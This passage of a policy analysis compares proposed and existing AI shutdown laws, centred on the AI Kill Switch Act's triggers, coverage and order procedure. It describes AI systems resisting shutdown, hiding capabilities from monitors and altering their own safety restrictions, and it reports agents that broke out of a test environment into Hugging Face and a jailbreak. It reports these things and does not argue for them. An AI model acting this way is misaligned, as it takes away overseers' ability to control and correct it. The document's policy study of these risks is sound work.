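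The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a signal, or periodic visits by inspectors who count the chips. Neither would stop a chip from working. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, and that a year is too long to wait.

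An amendment that Huizenga (2026) drafted in June for the annual defence bill starts more slowly, with a government assessment of which mechanisms might work. Industry has opposed the act, but Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the act's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November report in *MIT Technology Review*. That weakens any claim that tracking can't be done, but it doesn't contradict Nvidia's case against kill switches, because a chip can report its location without having a remote off switch.

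In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) named the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills likely to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills, presumably the same ones. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last one needed and expected the text within days. As of 5 December the act was not yet law.

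## Laws that require an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

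A law letting the government order a shutdown would probably change more than a law requiring developers to have an off switch. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June 2026, although no law required it to have that ability. The government had no law written for ordering shutdowns and had to use export controls.

### Duties and triggers

Lieu's draft bill for the U.S. House of Representatives, dated 13 July, would require CISA, DHS's cyber defence agency, to write rules for the companies the bill covers within 90 days of its becoming law. Those companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. A published summary of the bill he introduced ten days later gives the same figures.

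*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, also lists throttling as a requirement, but the draft only tells CISA to consider requiring it, along with other partial measures such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures come from O'Brien and colleagues' "deployment corrections" framework. If CISA left them out of its rules, a company would not have to prepare any step between suspending accounts and cutting everyone off.

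A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and DHS could issue an emergency order once it determined that one had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
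- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

Only the second trigger requires deaths or damage, so DHS could sometimes act early, while r (the share of the harm still to come, in the formula for harm averted) was high. But the list mainly describes systems that escape control, so it fits misuse badly. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude did what the hackers asked. DHS might argue that Anthropic had not intended this, but under the second trigger it would have to wait for deaths or $100 million in damage.

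The bill may not cover both events that its sponsors cite. They said in their announcement that it addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in and the June order. But the June order followed a jailbreak of Fable 5, and a jailbreak by a user is not on the list.

The break-in may fall outside the draft for a different reason. The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the break-in began during a test, using a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could answer that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left it. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence.

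### Which companies and copies the bill covers

The bill applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company and its affiliates together had at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith expected few companies to reach that revenue threshold.

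Finally, the company must operate the technology and offer it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The table applies these tests to invented companies, assuming that all their models meet the training-cost requirement.

| Invented company | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Earned $2 billion last year from an API to its own model | Yes |
| Publishes its model's weights and sells no access | Probably not |
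| Publishes the weights and earned $600 million from a hosted version | Yes, but perhaps only for the hosted version |
| One of ten cloud companies that each earned $120 million hosting the same open model | No |
| Launched its first model this year and has already earned $1 billion | Not until next year |

A download page is probably not a "similar mechanism" to an interface or a hosted service, because those leave the model on the provider's machines. A company that only publishes weights also doesn't operate the model for anyone, and free downloads bring in no revenue.

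The duty is less clear for a company that both publishes a model and hosts it. The company would have to be able to stop inference, but the draft does not specify on whose machines. If the duty covers only the company's own servers, users could respond to a shutdown by downloading the model or finding another host. If it covers every copy, the company could not publish the weights without a lock that downloaders cannot remove, and nobody has such a lock. The narrower reading seems more likely, since Congress would presumably be more explicit if it meant to ban open release by the largest companies.

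The same ambiguity affects closed models that run on customers' machines. Under the broader reading, Anthropic would have to build a remote off switch into Claude Gov, something the Pentagon feared it had already done.

CISA could change the coverage later without going back to Congress. The draft requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and to consider how companies make their weights available.

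A company could avoid the duty, the reports and the fines by publishing its next model's weights and not hosting it. Most companies have little incentive to do this. A provider can already stop its own servers, so compliance should be fairly cheap, while giving up hosting would cost it at least the $500 million that brought it under the bill. The incentive is stronger for a company that makes its money from something else, such as chips or advertising.

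The larger weakness is that the bill covers only the copies that providers can already stop. Lieu partly answered this objection in a CNBC interview that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) republished in August. He argued that Congress should act that year because advanced closed-weight models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. That argument holds until open models become as capable.

### California's SB 1047

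California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Fortune (2024) reported that their developers would have needed a "full shutdown" capability. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a model, the model itself and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to be able to stop its own copies but not those controlled by others, a question H.R. 9917 leaves open.

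SB 1047 went further than the federal bill in two respects. Developers needed the shutdown capability before they began training a model, so the duty covered models still in internal testing, as OpenAI's was when it broke into Hugging Face. SB 1047 also required companies that rent out computing power to be able to shut down the machines used by any customer who rented enough to train a covered model. This could have reached someone running an open or stolen model on a large rented cluster, but not someone renting a few chips.

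Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The objection applies equally to H.R. 9917, which uses the same $100 million figure and adds a revenue test.

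On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked together to defeat security protocols. An order to state agencies is a weaker basis than a statute for new duties on companies. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would, among other things, ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

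### Withdrawal and recall in Europe

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as an attempt to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. A provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's timetable let the Commission start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026.

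Article 93 makes no exception for open weights. The act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission could therefore require the developer of a large open model to take down its download page. It could also request a recall, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

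National authorities can also act against businesses that use an AI system, which could include a company that has built a downloaded model into its product. They would find it much harder to act against a criminal who runs a private copy.

The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, also call for a more literal off switch, a "stop" button or similar procedure for the person overseeing the system. Because the user controls this switch, it can work on a locally held copy. But like the Pentagon's control over Claude Gov, it does not protect against harm the user intends.

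China's rules are closer to a duty to ban accounts. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal to respond with steps such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. The duty applies to services for the public in China, and it too depends on the provider running the model.

### Who gives the order, and on what evidence

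Under H.R. 9917, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to issue an order, acting through CISA's director and consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require an outside technical assessment or a judge's approval.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A model could be offline for a week before the company learned that its request had failed, possibly without being given a reason. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for orders and no test for lifting them.

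Few companies would risk defying an order. Fines for breaking the emergency rules could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* said the catch was that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. On the right, *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warned in its headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". "On a whim" is too strong, because the bill lists its triggers and allows an appeal to a court. Still, the official who declares the incident also hears the first appeal, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year makes it easy to imagine an administration using the power against a company it was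 quarrelling with.

Supporters answer that somebody has to have the authority. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model they lose control of, and that Congress should act before a crisis. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show whom those voters would trust to use it.

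The bill would improve on the June order's procedure. DHS would have to report to Congress on the determination behind each order, which would cover some of what the four House members had to ask Lutnick. However, the draft sets no deadline for the report, and it exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws. DHS also would not have to consider whether users could get the same help from another model, which largely determines s, the share of the stopped harm that resumes.

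DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raised a more practical doubt, that the law would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. The draft does give DHS ways to check, including audits and on-site inspections after a shutdown. It depends more on the companies before a shutdown order, because they would often be the first to know about an incident. In the formula, the bill raises one part of d, the chance that somebody acts on a known problem. The reporting duty helps with the other part only if companies notice the problem and admit it.

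### Services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that shutdown orders could interrupt the work of businesses that rely on a model. The draft addresses this mostly at the rule-making stage, when CISA must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The emergency section has no such requirement. After an order, the company must notify operators and users "to the extent practicable", so a hospital might be notified only after the model has stopped.

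SB 1047 would have required developers to take the risk to critical infrastructure into account when shutting down a model. CISA's rules could similarly require an agreed fallback for safety-critical customers, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended. TechTarget reported that some companies had already started adding terms resembling a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said. His prediction is plausible for customers who worry about a faulty agent, but less so for foreign governments, which after June were looking for AI that Washington could not switch off.

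### The bill's prospects

By late October 2026 the bill had twelve cosponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives, only two of them Republicans. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

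Congress is also arguing over how far federal AI law should override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown requirement like California's does not obviously fall into any of those categories. Lieu accepts that federal rules could replace weaker state ones, but Broadband Breakfast reported that he would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter rules.
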